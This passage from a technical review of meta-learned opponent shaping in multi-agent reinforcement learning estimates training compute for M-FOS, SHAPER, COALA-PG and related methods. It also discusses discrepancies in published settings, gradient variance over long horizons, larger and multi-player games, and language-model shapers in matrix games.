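In the matrix games used to train M-FOS, an opponent can compute an exact update from a single pair of policies, so the 4,096 entries in the batch are separate opponents. In the Coin Game, all 512 games seem to train a single opponent. Lee and colleagues count about 900 self-play trials for their Coin Game version of M-FOS, which is consistent with one trial per outer update if some of the 1,000 updates went to naive opponents. On these figures, M-FOS trained against about 4.2 million opponents in the IPD and 1,000 in the Coin Game.

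### What the 960 GPU-hours covered

Khan and colleagues give a training time only for IPD in the Matrix. They had 32 A40 and 32 A100 graphics processors, in machines of eight, and ran each experiment on eight processors. Training took approximately five days:

8 GPUs × 5 days × 24 hours = 960 GPU-hours

Training for 3.2 × 10¹² steps in 3.456 million GPU-seconds is a rate of about 930,000 steps per GPU-second. The time includes opponents' learning and the optimiser's updates to the shaper.

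This rate is possible because the networks are tiny and the games run in parallel. Each GPU would handle 125 of the thousand candidates, or 6,250 games at once, and advance every game by about 148 moves a second. An inner episode of 128 moves, followed by an opponent update, would take 0.86 seconds.

The hardware can also handle the arithmetic. Running SHAPER's network of 21,896 parameters once takes roughly 44,000 operations if each parameter is used once. If the opponent's network is about the same size, a step of play, including the opponent's learning, takes around eight such runs, as in Khan and colleagues' Coin Game. At 930,000 steps a second, this is about 0.3 trillion operations per second, less than 2% of an A100's peak at standard precision. The true figure is higher because the convolutional part of the network reuses its weights across the grid, but even ten times as many operations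 would be less than 20% of the peak. The step count and the reported training time are therefore compatible, although this does not prove that the printed settings produced the published results.

The training times also suggest that simulating the game and training the opponents took most of the time, rather than the shaper's own network. The Good Shepherd has 3,892 parameters in IPD in the Matrix and M-FOS has 29,024, yet Khan and colleagues report roughly five days for both, as for SHAPER. A smaller shaper would therefore probably save little time.

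The figure of 960 GPU-hours is approximate. The reported training time of "approximately 5 days" could be off by a day or more, and each day would change the total by about 200 GPU-hours. Khan and colleagues also used a mixture of A100, A40 and V100 GPUs, which run at different speeds, so an hour on one type is not equivalent to an hour on another. They did not specify which GPUs trained which shaper.

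### Printed settings and released settings

For SHAPER in the IPD, Lee and colleagues found that the paper and the released configuration files disagree on three settings.

| Setting | Printed | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Generations | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Units in the recurrent layer | 25 | 16 |
| ES learning rate | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Only the number of generations has a large direct effect on the budget. Reducing it to 1,000 and keeping the other printed values lowers the total from 5 trillion steps to 1 trillion. The learning rate may explain part of the difference, since a shaper with a higher rate may need fewer generations.

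The number of recurrent units can be checked against SHAPER's total parameter count in the matrix games, which Khan and colleagues give as 1,104. A gated recurrent layer of the kind they used has three sets of weights. With 16 units and five inputs, one for each IPD state, each set has 16 × (5 + 16 + 1) = 352 parameters, making 1,056 in all. Two output layers without bias terms, one for the two actions and one for the predicted value, add 48, which gives exactly 1,104. With 25 units the total would be 2,400. Khan and colleagues also say that they tried sizes of 8, 16 and 32, which do not include 25, so the released file is almost certainly right on this setting.

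This also makes the printed 5,000 generations less credible, because that figure comes from the same list. It doesn't settle the matter, because UCL DARK warn in the Pax README that some configuration files may be out of date, and someone could have shortened the run after publication. Retraining hasn't settled it either. Lee and colleagues trained SHAPER for 1,000 generations, and it fell slightly short of their own test for a successful reproduction in the IPD. But they also used shorter trials, of 50 episodes with 20 rounds each, which could explain the shortfall.

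M-FOS has a similar discrepancy. Lu and colleagues report a PPO learning rate of 0.0002 for all three matrix games, but their released script for naive opponents uses 0.002. In matching pennies, Lee and colleagues reached a score of 0.134 with the reported rate and 0.194 with the script's rate, while Lu and colleagues reported 0.20. Someone who followed the reported settings could conclude that M-FOS needs a longer run, when changing the learning rate would be enough.

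In their Coin Game reproduction, Lee and colleagues ran the M-FOS authors' code and averaged the results over outer updates 951 to 1,000. M-FOS earned 70.89 against a naive learner, well above the 44.26 that Lu and colleagues published. The original run may have stopped earlier, in which case the table overstates its budget. Differences in the code or random variation between runs could also explain the gap.

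### Repeated runs and tuning

The table gives the cost of a single training run. Lu and colleagues ran every experiment ten times. Their detailed results for the three matrix games cover 12 pairings trained with PPO and nine trained with the genetic algorithm. If each repetition was a separate training run, these results required 210 runs, not counting the Coin Game and several additional experiments.

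SHAPER's training curves in the matrix games cover five seeds, so the printed IPD settings imply 25 trillion steps for a single curve. Khan and colleagues also report results over five seeds for shapers playing each other in IPD in the Matrix, but they do not specify whether these were five separately trained shapers or five evaluations of the same one. Training SHAPER, M-FOS and the Good Shepherd five times each would have taken 3 × 5 × 960 = 14,400 GPU-hours. This was feasible on their hardware, since it would take a little over nine days with all 64 A40s and A100s running continuously.

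Repeated runs are also necessary because some fail. In the reproduction of M-FOS's Coin Game result with the authors' code, two of three seeds passed. At that success rate, getting one working shaper would take an average of 1.5 runs.

Tuning could take much more compute than repeating runs. For each of the three shapers, Khan and colleagues searched over three network sizes, four learning rates for the opponent, three discount factors for the opponent and four population sizes. They do not say how many combinations they tried. Changing one setting at a time from a base population of 1,000 would take 11 runs per shaper, but only about as much compute as nine runs at that population, because smaller populations need less. Trying every combination would take 144 runs, equivalent to about 68 at a population of 1,000. Researchers often cut tuning runs short, and Khan and colleagues may have done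 most of their tuning in the games that need less compute. If they had tuned SHAPER in IPD in the Matrix with full-length runs, the search would have taken between about 8,500 and 66,000 GPU-hours, compared with 960 for the final run.

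## Experiments on the length of the opponent's learning

The budgets in the previous section cover very different horizons. In the Coin Game, M-FOS's opponents made 16 updates per trial, while SHAPER's probably made 600. A longer trial adds steps and opponent updates in proportion to its length, and it can also make each outer update less reliable, so that training needs more of them. How many more depends on the method, so the compute and samples needed are hard to predict from the horizon alone.

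### Unstable derivatives and long memories

Methods that differentiate through the opponent's learning are the most sensitive to length. Write φₘ for the opponent's parameters after m updates, α for its step size and Hₘ for the matrix of second derivatives of its return at that point. With the shaper's policy held fixed, the effect of an early change on the parameters after M updates is a product of M matrices:

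∂φ_M / ∂φ₀ = (I + αH_{M−1}) × … × (I + αH₁) × (I + αH₀)

If each factor increases a disturbance by 10%, seven updates roughly double it and 100 updates multiply it by almost 14,000. If each factor shrinks it by 10%, less than 0.003% of it is left after 100 updates, and the shaper gets no useful signal from its early moves.

Meta-MAPG handled only seven updates in the IPD, but Lu and colleagues' variant with exact returns handled 100 and scored −1.25 against a naive learner. Differentiating through 100 updates is therefore feasible when each policy has only five parameters. Sampling noise probably caused much of Meta-MAPG's difficulty, although Lu and colleagues do not explain the limit of seven.

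M-FOS, SHAPER, COALA-PG and DUOS all avoid this chain, but the sensitivity behind it still affects them. If a small difference in early play leads the opponent to a different final policy, the total reward varies widely from one trial to the next, and this variation acts as noise in the optimisation.

A longer trial also requires a longer memory. In IPD in the Matrix, a trial of 500 episodes contains 64,000 moves. A recurrent network's computation grows in proportion to this number, whereas an attention layer that compared each move with every earlier one would make about two billion comparisons per game. Meulemans and colleagues chose a recurrent design called Hawk for COALA-PG because its time and memory use grow only linearly. But a recurrent network must summarise the whole trial in a fixed number of units, and SHAPER had 32 for those 64,000 moves.

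### Noise in policy gradients and evolution strategies

A policy-gradient method such as PPO has to decide how much each move contributed to the reward. Let L = M × T be the number of moves in a trial, J the total reward and b a baseline, such as the average total reward. In its simplest form, the gradient estimate from one trial is

g = (J − b) × Σ sₗ

where sₗ is the change in parameters that would make move l more likely. The terms sₗ average zero and are uncorrelated, so the variance of their sum is L × F, where F is the average squared length of one term. If the total reward has variance V and is roughly independent of that sum, then

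variance of g ≈ L × F × V

V also grows with the length of the trial. If each move adds independent noise of variance v to the reward, then V = L × v and the variance of g grows with L². Crediting each move only with the rewards that follow it halves the variance of g, and a good value predictor reduces it further. If chance events early in the trial affect the opponent for the rest of it, V grows faster than L, and the variance of g grows faster than L².

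M-FOS's Coin Game trials had 256 moves, so a trial of 64,000 moves is 250 times as long. By this rule of thumb, its gradient estimate has about 62,500 times the variance. It may not need 62,500 times as many trials, because the true gradient may grow too. If the benefit of good shaping grows in proportion to the trial's length, the signal-to-noise ratio may hardly change. If only a few early moves matter and their total benefit is fixed, the number of trials needed grows with L².

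ES gives one score to each whole trial. A candidate with noise ε contributes Jε/σ to the estimate, where σ is the scale of the noise. With d parameters and the average score subtracted, its variance is

variance of one candidate's contribution ≈ d × V / σ²

The variance of the total reward, V, still grows with length, but ES has a factor of d/σ² in place of the extra factor of L that comes from adding up a term for every move. ES is therefore a good choice when trials are long and networks are small.

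A larger network generally needs more candidates to estimate the gradient equally well. When the scores have no noise and the reward changes linearly with the parameters, the cosine of the angle between the ES estimate and the true gradient is about √(P / (P + d)), where P is the number of independent candidates and d the number of parameters. With 1,000 candidates, the cosine is 0.69 for SHAPER's matrix-game network, which has 1,104 parameters, 0.21 for the 21,896 parameters it used in IPD in the Matrix, and 0.03 for a network with a million parameters. Keeping it constant requires the population to grow in proportion to the number of parameters, and every extra candidate has to play at least one full trial. A smaller population is enough if most parameters hardly affect the reward, since errors in those directions do little harm.

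Another way to reduce noise, while keeping policy gradients, is to give the shaper fewer choices. In the matrix games, M-FOS picks five cooperation probabilities once per episode instead of choosing each move, so PPO has only 100 choices to credit in a trial of 100 episodes. Lee and colleagues meta-train DUOS similarly, adding random noise to the five changes in the policy after each episode and reinforcing the changes that led to higher returns. They also play four trials from the same starting policies and compare each with the average of the other three, which removes the noise due to a lucky or unlucky start. In both methods, making the episodes longer doesn't add choices.

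### ES and PPO in the same games

Khan and colleagues trained M-FOS with both optimisers in three games. The table shows the shaper's reward per episode in two of them after play had settled, first in their usual test and then in one where the opponent learned for much longer.

| Agent | Coin Game, usual test | Coin Game, 5,000 episodes | IPD in the Matrix, usual test | IPD in the Matrix, 1,000 episodes |
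|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPER, ES | 4.63 | 5.21 | 22.44 | 21.94 |
| M-FOS, ES | 3.13 | 3.12 | 15.49 | 14.69 |
| M-FOS, PPO | 0.94 | 0.85 | 7.42 | 7.58 |
| Good Shepherd, ES | 5.44 | 5.38 | 16.16 | 15.43 |
| Naive learner against another | 0.47 | 0.44 | 5.56 | 5.56 |

In IPD in the Matrix, M-FOS scored 15.49 with ES and 7.42 with PPO. A naive learner that had finished training before it met a new opponent scored 6.33, so the PPO version was barely shaping its opponent. In the third game, matching pennies on the same kind of grid, M-FOS scored 0.11 with ES and 0.04 with PPO.

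These results fit the variance argument but do not isolate the effect of length. Khan and colleagues do not report the settings for the PPO version, so it may have been trained for fewer environment steps. A flaw in how M-FOS assigns credit may also have hurt the PPO version. The flaw grows with the number of parallel games, and Khan and colleagues used 50 in this setting.

PPO did much better when the shaper had only 100 choices to make. Lu and colleagues compared it with their genetic algorithm, which, like ES, scores whole trials. In the IPD, PPO did better against a naive learner but worse against LOLA (−1.03 versus −0.73). In matching pennies, PPO scored higher against all three types of opponent, and in the game of chicken the two methods were almost level. A horizon of 100 opponent updates is therefore not in itself an obstacle to PPO. Its trouble in IPD in the Matrix came from some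 combination of more moves, sampled play and how the method assigned credit.

### How COALA-PG assigns credit

COALA-PG balances what a move earns now against its effect on the opponent's later play in all B parallel games. For move l in game b, let N be the reward still to come in the current episode of that game, and let F_k be the reward that game k will earn in all later episodes. The estimator that Meulemans and colleagues derive is

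∇J = E[ Σ_b Σ_l s_{b,l} × (N + F₁ + … + F_B) / B ]

Meulemans and colleagues reconstructed M-FOS's rule from its code and found that it divides the later rewards by B but not N.

Suppose that B is 16, and that by cooperating now the shaper loses one point but changes the opponent's update enough to gain 0.1 points later in each game. The later gain totals 1.6 points, so cooperating is worthwhile. M-FOS's rule discourages cooperation because it compares the one-point loss with the average gain of 0.1. COALA-PG divides the loss by 16 as well, so it correctly encourages cooperation. The error disappears when B is 1, which probably explains why M-FOS worked so well with PPO in the original matrix games, where opponents computed exact updates.

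In the IPD, Meulemans and colleagues trained agents with the same recurrent network using either COALA-PG or M-FOS's rule, tuning both methods. Each trial had 20 opponent updates, with 10 rounds per episode. Agents trained with COALA-PG first got the naive learner to defect less, then exploited it towards the end of the trial. Those trained with M-FOS's rule defected from the start and earned less. A version of COALA-PG that treated the parallel games as unrelated did no better than M-FOS. When the training pool contained other shapers as well as naive learners, agents trained with COALA-PG cooperated with one another, while those trained with M-FOS's rule ended in mutual defection.

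The other test was CleanUp-lite, where two agents on a small grid collect apples that grow only while the river is clean. Either agent can clean the river or zap the other, which freezes it for five steps. COALA-PG's shapers got naive opponents to do more of the cleaning and zap less over 100 updates, and earned more than shapers trained with the other two rules. Meulemans and colleagues used five random seeds in each experiment.

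Lee and colleagues confirmed part of this. They found no released code, so they rebuilt the method from the paper and trained it in the IPD against naive learners alone. Two runs scored 1.38 and 1.40, on a scale where mutual cooperation scores 1 per round, and both learned faster than the original. But the reconstruction didn't reproduce the cooperation in mixed pools, recovering 3.5% of the effect when their test required 50%.

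COALA-PG's published settings imply about 1.2 billion environment steps for the IPD:

3,000 outer updates × 128 opponents × 16 games × 20 episodes × 10 rounds ≈ 1.2 × 10⁹

COALA-PG's total is roughly 800 times smaller than the trillion steps for SHAPER in the IPD with the released generation count. Most of the difference comes from COALA-PG's trials, which were 50 times shorter in moves and used about a sixth as many parallel games. It used only 2.6 times fewer trials. The two methods therefore needed similar numbers of trials, but for different tasks, which is weak evidence that COALA-PG needs fewer steps for a given horizon. In CleanUp-lite, with 6,400 moves per trial, its total rises to about 3.1 × 10¹¹ steps.

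Meulemans and colleagues did not compare COALA-PG with a shaper trained with ES. Their experiments show that policy gradients work much better when credit is assigned correctly, but not whether COALA-PG would match ES on a trial of 64,000 moves. COALA-PG removes a systematic error from the gradient, but the random error still tends to grow with the number of moves.

### Testing shapers on longer and shorter trials

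If a shaper keeps working beyond the length of its training trials, it does not need to be trained at the full horizon. The two longer tests in the table are encouraging. Khan and colleagues' settings probably mean that they trained SHAPER with 600 episodes per trial in the Coin Game. When they then let new opponents learn for 5,000 episodes, SHAPER's score rose from 4.63 to 5.21. Training on 5,000 episodes would have taken more than eight times as many steps per trial. In IPD in the Matrix, they trained SHAPER with 500 episodes per trial and let new opponents learn for 1,000, and its score fell slightly, from 22.44 to 21.94.

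But these scores measure the reward after it has stopped changing. By then, the opponent may have settled on a policy, so that additional episodes mostly repeat the same play. The Good Shepherd also kept its scores, although it has no memory and cannot track how its opponent has changed. So the test mainly shows that the opponent did not eventually learn to escape the shaper's influence, and does not show that SHAPER could carry out a plan that takes 5,000 episodes to work. The longer test in matching pennies adds little, because every average reward matches the usual test to two decimal places. The shapers may have converged already, or the table may repeat the earlier figures.

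Khan and colleagues also tested a much shorter horizon in the IPD by freezing the opponent's policy after two updates. SHAPER had not been trained against such an opponent, but it detected the change and switched to exploiting the frozen policy, scoring −0.8 per round. A version without memory between episodes scored −1.25. SHAPER usually scored about −0.1 in this game, so it still lost most of the benefit of a long trial, as two updates left it little time to make the opponent cooperative.

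Lee and colleagues found a larger drop when they shortened the trials. SHAPER earned 3.63 per round in the IPD when trained on the original 100 episodes of 100 rounds each, but 2.67 when they moved the same model to 50 episodes of 20 rounds. Payoffs range from 0 to 5 and mutual cooperation gives 3, so the model went from clearly exploiting its opponent to earning less than it would from mutual cooperation. When they trained SHAPER from scratch on the shorter format, it earned 2.97, recovering about a third of the loss.

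The results are compatible, partly because a shaper has to invest before it earns. Suppose it eventually earns b per round, and the teaching phase costs it a fixed total of c compared with earning b from the start, measured in episodes' worth of reward per round. Its average over M episodes is then

average = b − c / M

A longer trial spreads the reward lost to teaching over more episodes. If Lee and colleagues averaged over the whole trial, as they did in their tournament, the scores of 3.63 and 2.67 fit this formula with b = 4.59 and c = 96. A long-run reward of 4.59 is possible, since a player who always defects against a cooperator earns 5. Halving the number of episodes could therefore explain the whole drop, even if the shaper played exactly as before. Khan and colleagues exclude the teaching phase from their scores, so this effect cannot appear in them.

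Lee and colleagues also cut the rounds per episode from 100 to 20, which could have contributed to the drop. Shorter episodes reveal less about the opponent's current policy, leave less time to exploit it before the next update, and make the opponent's learning noisier. In matching pennies, Khan and colleagues found that episode length affected whether SHAPER needed memory between episodes. With two rounds per episode, it won 0.5 points per round, but nothing when they erased its memory between episodes. With 100 rounds, it won 0.5 points per round with or without that memory, because it could work out the opponent's policy within a single episode.

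The retrained model's better score suggests that some of the loss came from a strategy that did not suit the new format. The mismatch was more serious in matching pennies. Lee and colleagues set targets of 0.34 for one player's role and 0.52 for the other's, each halfway between the transferred model's score and its score in the original format. The transferred model therefore scored below both targets, while models trained on the short format reached 0.72 and 0.76. A similar mismatch may have hurt COALA-PG, which came last in Lee and colleagues' IPD tournament. It had trained on 20 episodes of 10 rounds but played 50 episodes of 20 rounds in the tournament.

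Lee and colleagues tested agents on shorter trials than they were trained on. Training on short trials and deploying on longer ones could reduce the compute needed, but the evidence that this works comes from Khan and colleagues' two games, and it may not work for other shapers. COALA-PG's agents learned to exploit their opponents near the end of the trial, when the opponents had little time left to respond. If such an agent timed its exploitation by the length of its training trials, a longer deployment would give the opponent time to learn to defect.

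### Training on shorter trials

Cutting every training trial short reduces the cost per trial but can change what the shaper learns. Suppose that teaching the opponent takes n episodes, that each costs the shaper c′ compared with simply defecting, and that every later episode gains it g. Over K episodes, teaching pays only if

K > n × (1 + c′ / g)

If teaching takes 20 episodes, lowers the payoff by 0.5 per round and later raises it by 1.5, the threshold is just under 27 episodes. An optimiser trained on 25-episode trials will learn not to teach, no matter how many it runs. With 30-episode trials it will learn to teach, but it may learn a faster and less thorough method than it would with 500-episode trials. The saving from shorter trials therefore depends on knowing roughly how long shaping takes, which a designer may not know in advance for a new game.

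A value predictor can reduce the effect of cutting a trial off after episode K. The optimiser adds the predictor's estimate of the reward from the rest of the trial, which would otherwise count as zero. But a predictor trained only on short trials has no data on how opponents behave later.

Starting the opponent partway through its learning is another way to shorten a trial. Meulemans and colleagues did this in CleanUp-lite, where they trained several shapers together with naive learners. A naive learner starting from scratch might need too many episodes to play well, so they gave each one a copy of a current shaper's parameters. This let them shorten the trial to five opponent updates, from the 100 they used against naive learners alone. But they also ran ten times as many outer updates with twice as many parallel games, so each shaper still trained for about 3.1 × 10¹¹ steps. These shapers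 get little practice against beginners, which could matter if a real opponent starts from scratch.

Lee and colleagues keep the full trial but give its early part more weight. DUOS trains on lifetimes of 100 updates and maximises the average of four scores, which are the mean values of the policies up to updates 10, 25, 50 and 100. The first 11 of the 101 policies receive 44% of the weight, and the last 50 receive 12%. This favours rules that adapt quickly but still counts later performance. In the IPD tournament, the resulting rule earned 2.18 per round over 50 episodes and 1.95 over 10. Without a comparable rule trained on a single horizon, it is hard to tell how much the averaging contributed. Averaging doesn't reduce the compute or samples needed for an individual training run, since every lifetime still has 100 updates, but one run may be able to replace several.

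Gradually lengthening the trials during training could reduce the number of steps needed. If a quarter of the outer updates used trials of 10% of the final length, and the other quarters used 25%, 50% and 100%, the run would need 46% as many steps as one that used full trials throughout. The shaper would learn basic play and quick responses in the short trials, then refine its long-term strategy in the longer ones. The risk is that the shaper first learns to defect, because teaching the opponent isn't worthwhile in a short trial, and then has to unlearn this. M-FOS, SHAPER, COALA-PG and DUOS each kept the length of the training trial fixed within a run, so their results do not show whether the reduction in steps outweighs this risk.

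Single-agent meta-learning provides some evidence for the idea. A learned optimiser is a small neural network that replaces a hand-designed rule such as Adam for training other networks. Training the optimiser itself requires using it in many training runs, and long runs take a lot of compute. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* that existing methods waste compute on short runs. Their method, ELO, moves this compute to the longer runs on which the optimiser fails, and adds expert supervision to keep training stable. One of the resulting optimisers outperformed well-tuned versions of AdamW and Muon, two hand-designed rules, in training GPT-2 language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters. Its meta-training took the equivalent of less than seven hours on one H100 GPU. However, a learned optimiser works on a fixed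 task, whereas a shaper's opponent responds to what the shaper does, so a strategy that works early in a trial can lead the opponent to behave differently later.

### Isolating the effect of the horizon

None of these experiments changes only the number of opponent updates and measures how much training a shaper needs to reach a fixed score. Fung and colleagues reported exponential growth in matching pennies with the number of past moves that a tabular shaper could see, not with the number of opponent updates. Comparisons between M-FOS, SHAPER and COALA-PG change the game, the batch size and the optimiser along with the horizon.

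The closest experiment is by Meulemans and colleagues, who trained pairs of LOLA agents in the IPD with exact gradients and varied how many opponent updates each agent looked ahead, from 1 to 20. Pairs that looked a few steps ahead learned to cooperate, whereas pairs that looked far ahead earned low rewards. Agents that looked far ahead could still shape a naive learner. When Meulemans and colleagues fixed the policy of an agent that looked 20 steps ahead and trained a new naive learner against it, the policy extorted the learner into unfair cooperation. Two such agents did badly together because each was trying to extort the other. Adding the ordinary gradient, which treats the other agent's policy as fixed, improved the results at long look-aheads.

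This experiment measured final rewards, not the compute or samples used in training. A longer horizon can make a shaper better against naive learners but worse against other shapers, so the compute and samples needed to reach a given score depend on the opponents.

The number of updates is also an inconsistent measure of how long an opponent learns. In the Coin Game, M-FOS's opponents made 16 updates of 80 passes over the data each, or 1,280 passes in total. SHAPER's opponents made 600 updates of two passes each, or 1,200 in total. SHAPER's horizon was therefore 37.5 times as long as M-FOS's in updates, but slightly shorter in passes. Neither count is complete, because SHAPER's opponents collected new data after every two passes, while M-FOS's reused each batch 80 times. An opponent with a smaller step size also needs more updates to change its policy by the same amount. A controlled experiment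 would have to fix the opponent's learning rule and step size, the episode length and the number of parallel games, and vary only how long the opponent learns.

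## Experiments in larger games, with more players and with language models

The cost formula has no factor for the size of the game. A bigger board or a third player raises the cost only if it requires longer episodes, longer trials, more candidates or more arithmetic per move. Researchers moving to a harder game have usually changed several of these at once, as the settings for SHAPER show. The Coin Game row uses what its settings probably mean.

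| Game | Board | SHAPER's parameters | Moves per inner episode | Steps per outer update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPD | none | 1,104 | 100 | 1.0 × 10⁹ |
| Coin Game | 3 by 3 | 2,272 | 16 | 3.8 × 10⁹ |
| IPD in the Matrix | 8 by 8 | 21,896 | 128 | 3.2 × 10⁹ |

From the first game to the last, the network grew twentyfold, but the steps per outer update only about tripled. SHAPER's reported total is lower for IPD in the Matrix than for the plain IPD because the run had a fifth as many generations. This doesn't mean the bigger game is easier, since researchers set their budgets partly by the compute available. Khan and colleagues trained on the largest board their compute allowed.

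### What a larger board would require

Melting Pot's version of the game has 345 squares, compared with 64 in Khan and colleagues' version. Agents see only a limited area in front of them, so a larger board doesn't necessarily require a larger network, but agents do have to walk farther. Ignoring walls and turns, the average distance between two random squares is 5.25 moves on the small board and 12.6 on the large one. To fit in the same number of interactions, an episode on the large board would need about 2.4 times as many moves, or 308 instead of 128.

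Untrained agents would be affected more than this. An agent moving at random takes at least 5.4 times as long to find a particular square, and neither player can earn anything until both have found a coin and one has hit the other with the beam. Opponents would probably need more updates, longer episodes or both before they learned any behaviour worth shaping.

Khan and colleagues wrote their own version of the Melting Pot game because their training depends on running thousands of games at once on a graphics processor with JAX, which Melting Pot's code does not support. Their version gives agents the contents of the grid directly instead of an image. It has no walls, and players start with no coins instead of one of each type, which makes it easier to commit to pure cooperation or defection. It is harder in one respect, because coins appear in random places.

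SHAPER's strategy may also depend on the small board. Early in a trial, it picks up almost all the coins, especially the "defect" ones, which leaves the opponent with mostly "cooperate" coins. The opponent then earns some reward while holding them and learns to collect more. On a board with five times as many squares, a shaper might not reach the "defect" coins in time and would need another way to influence what the opponent learns.

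### The flaw in the Coin Game

The Coin Game looks much harder than a matrix game. With two players and one coin of each colour, the 3 by 3 board has 9⁴ = 6,561 arrangements, while matching pennies played once has a single state. M-FOS and SHAPER both used the 3 by 3 board instead of the original 5 by 5 board, which has 25⁴ = 390,625 arrangements, about sixty times as many.

The Good Shepherd, which has no memory, scored 5.44 in the Coin Game, compared with 4.63 for SHAPER, but could not shape its opponent at all in matching pennies. Khan and colleagues attribute this difference to the Coin Game's board, where a player can see some of what just happened. If both players and a coin are on the same square, the players have almost certainly just raced for a coin that then reappeared beneath them, so one of them took a coin of the other's colour. A shaper can see this on the board and punish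 it without memory.

Comparing two games on the same 8 by 8 board separates the effect of board size from the effect of needing memory. With prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the Good Shepherd earned almost three times as much as a naive learner did against another naive learner. With matching pennies payoffs, it earned nothing, while SHAPER earned 0.14.

The Coin Game's second problem is that a shaper can score well without shaping its opponent. A trained shaper moves efficiently from the start, while each new opponent begins by wandering. Khan and colleagues found that a shaper could do well by taking every coin before the opponent reached it, which left the opponent with almost no experience to learn from. The high score then reflected only the shaper's ability to navigate. They changed the display so that each agent always sees itself at the centre of the board, and a new learner could then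 collect about as many coins as a trained or greedy opponent. They recommend checking that new learners can do this before interpreting a score as evidence of shaping.

Researchers still rely on the Coin Game. The newest comparison, by Lee and colleagues, covers four matrix games and the Coin Game. In the matrix games, DUOS also uses exact policy values during meta-training, which are harder to compute on a large grid. The evidence for meta-learned shaping in games larger than the Coin Game therefore comes mainly from Khan and colleagues' two 8 by 8 games and Meulemans and colleagues' CleanUp-lite.

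### Adding players

Adding players means running more networks and training more learners, though the number of environment steps stays the same because everyone moves in the same step. It also weakens the shaper's influence. In an n-player prisoner's dilemma where a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives every other player 2, a shaper with one opponent controls everything that opponent receives from others, but with five players it controls only 2 of the 8 points each learner can receive from the rest. If it punishes one defector by withholding cooperation, it also punishes three other players who may have cooperated.

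Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Leading the Pack*, used these payoffs in one of the first tests of shaping with more than two players. They extended SHAPER and LOLA to this prisoner's dilemma and three other games, each with three, four or five players:

- In Snowdrift, somebody has to shovel the road, and those who don't shovel benefit too.
- In the Tragedy of the Commons, everyone receives a benefit if enough players pay a cost.
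- In Stag Hunt, at least half the players must join the hunt, and those who stay out still share the catch.

The researchers first put a single shaper among naive learners and then varied the number of shapers. When there were several, evolution strategies perturbed and scored them as one group, and shapers never played with members of another group.

When only one player was a shaper, SHAPER generally produced a higher total reward across all players than LOLA did, although each shaper maximises only its own reward. SHAPER also exploited the naive learners in every three-player game. Its advantage shrank as the number of players grew, and in the larger games neither method reliably led to better collective outcomes than naive learning. SHAPER struggled most in Stag Hunt and the Tragedy of the Commons, where one player can do little without a majority.

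Difficulty also depended on how many of the players had to cooperate. Souly and colleagues found the Tragedy of the Commons easier with five players than with four, because both versions need at least three players to cooperate. If everyone chooses at random, this happens 31% of the time with four players and 50% with five, so learners are more likely to stumble on the good outcome in the larger game.

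Additional shapers helped in some games and hurt in others. Snowdrift needs only one player to shovel, and several shapers were better at determining which naive learner would do it. In the prisoner's dilemma, total reward was highest when about a third of the players were shapers, and fell when shapers became a majority and exploited the few remaining learners. In the Tragedy of the Commons and Stag Hunt, two shapers in a three-player game could coordinate, with one cooperating and the other defecting, but shapers failed to coordinate in larger groups.

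Souly and colleagues trained until the scores stopped changing, and give no training time, hardware or number of generations. Their settings do give the size of one outer update:

100 candidates × 10 opponent groups × 2 games × 1,000 episodes × 100 rounds = 2 × 10⁸ environment steps

This figure is the same with three players as with five. But with a single shaper, the number of learner updates rises from 2 million with three players to 4 million with five, because each opponent group contains four naive learners instead of two.

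The small population may have contributed to the weak results in larger groups. Souly and colleagues tested 100 candidates per generation, a tenth as many as Khan and colleagues used in the two-player IPD. For a network with about 1,100 parameters, the rule of thumb from the previous section gives a cosine of 0.29 between the estimated and true gradients, compared with 0.69 for 1,000 candidates. Evolving three shapers as one group triples the number of parameters and lowers the cosine to 0.17. Even with training until convergence, a larger population might have done better with five players, but nobody has published that experiment.

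The theoretical bound for tabular shapers grows far faster. A player who remembers one round distinguishes five states in a two-player game and 2⁵ + 1 = 33 in a five-player game. This raises the main exponent in Fung and colleagues' Case I bound, 2nD, from 40 to 660. A neural network can avoid most of this growth because the payoffs depend only on a player's own choice and how many others cooperate, which leaves 11 situations to distinguish, including the first round.

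Later work handles larger groups by dropping the outer loop. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports results for seven players in Commons Harvest Open, a Melting Pot game in which agents gather apples from bushes. Five copies of the agent from the best of ten training runs played alongside two exploiters and averaged a normalised score of 1.63, well ahead of ordinary PPO. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) explains that the method adds a term for every other player to each player's learning signal. It does not simulate any player's whole learning process. The seven-player result therefore shows that a form of shaping can work in a larger group, but not that M-FOS or SHAPER could be trained there with a reasonable amount of compute and data.

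### Language models as shapers and opponents

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, presented at ICLR 2026, introduced ShapeLLM, an adaptation of M-FOS and SHAPER for language models. Both players are copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google. The researchers compressed the model's weights to four bits each and trained only small added matrices, called adapters, and a layer that predicts future reward. Training ran on a single 40 GB A100 GPU.

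Each player receives the rules and payoffs in plain text and answers with one token, such as C or D. The shaper's prompt also contains the last joint move and a running count of each outcome in the trial. These counts replace SHAPER's recurrent memory, and unlike a full transcript, they add almost no text as the trial gets longer. They also discard the order of events, so they don't show whether a run of defections came early or late.

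One trial has five episodes of 20 rounds in five parallel games, so the opponent's learning horizon is only five updates. The table gives the average reward per round after training, across five seeds for the shapers and five or ten for the naive pairs.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPD | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
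| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In this version of the IPD, a player scores 4 for defecting against a cooperator and 1 when both defect, so the shaper scored almost the maximum. The researchers also gave a shaper a bonus for mutual cooperation, and it got its opponent to cooperate too. That opponent averaged 2.86, compared with 1.00 when it played another naive learner.

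The extra information in the prompt does not explain these results. When a naive learner received counts of the outcomes within each episode, the IPD still ended in mutual defection and matching pennies stayed close to a draw. In chicken, the learner with the counts usually won under the original action labels, but it always lost when the researchers relabeled its opponent's actions, which changed how that opponent initially played.

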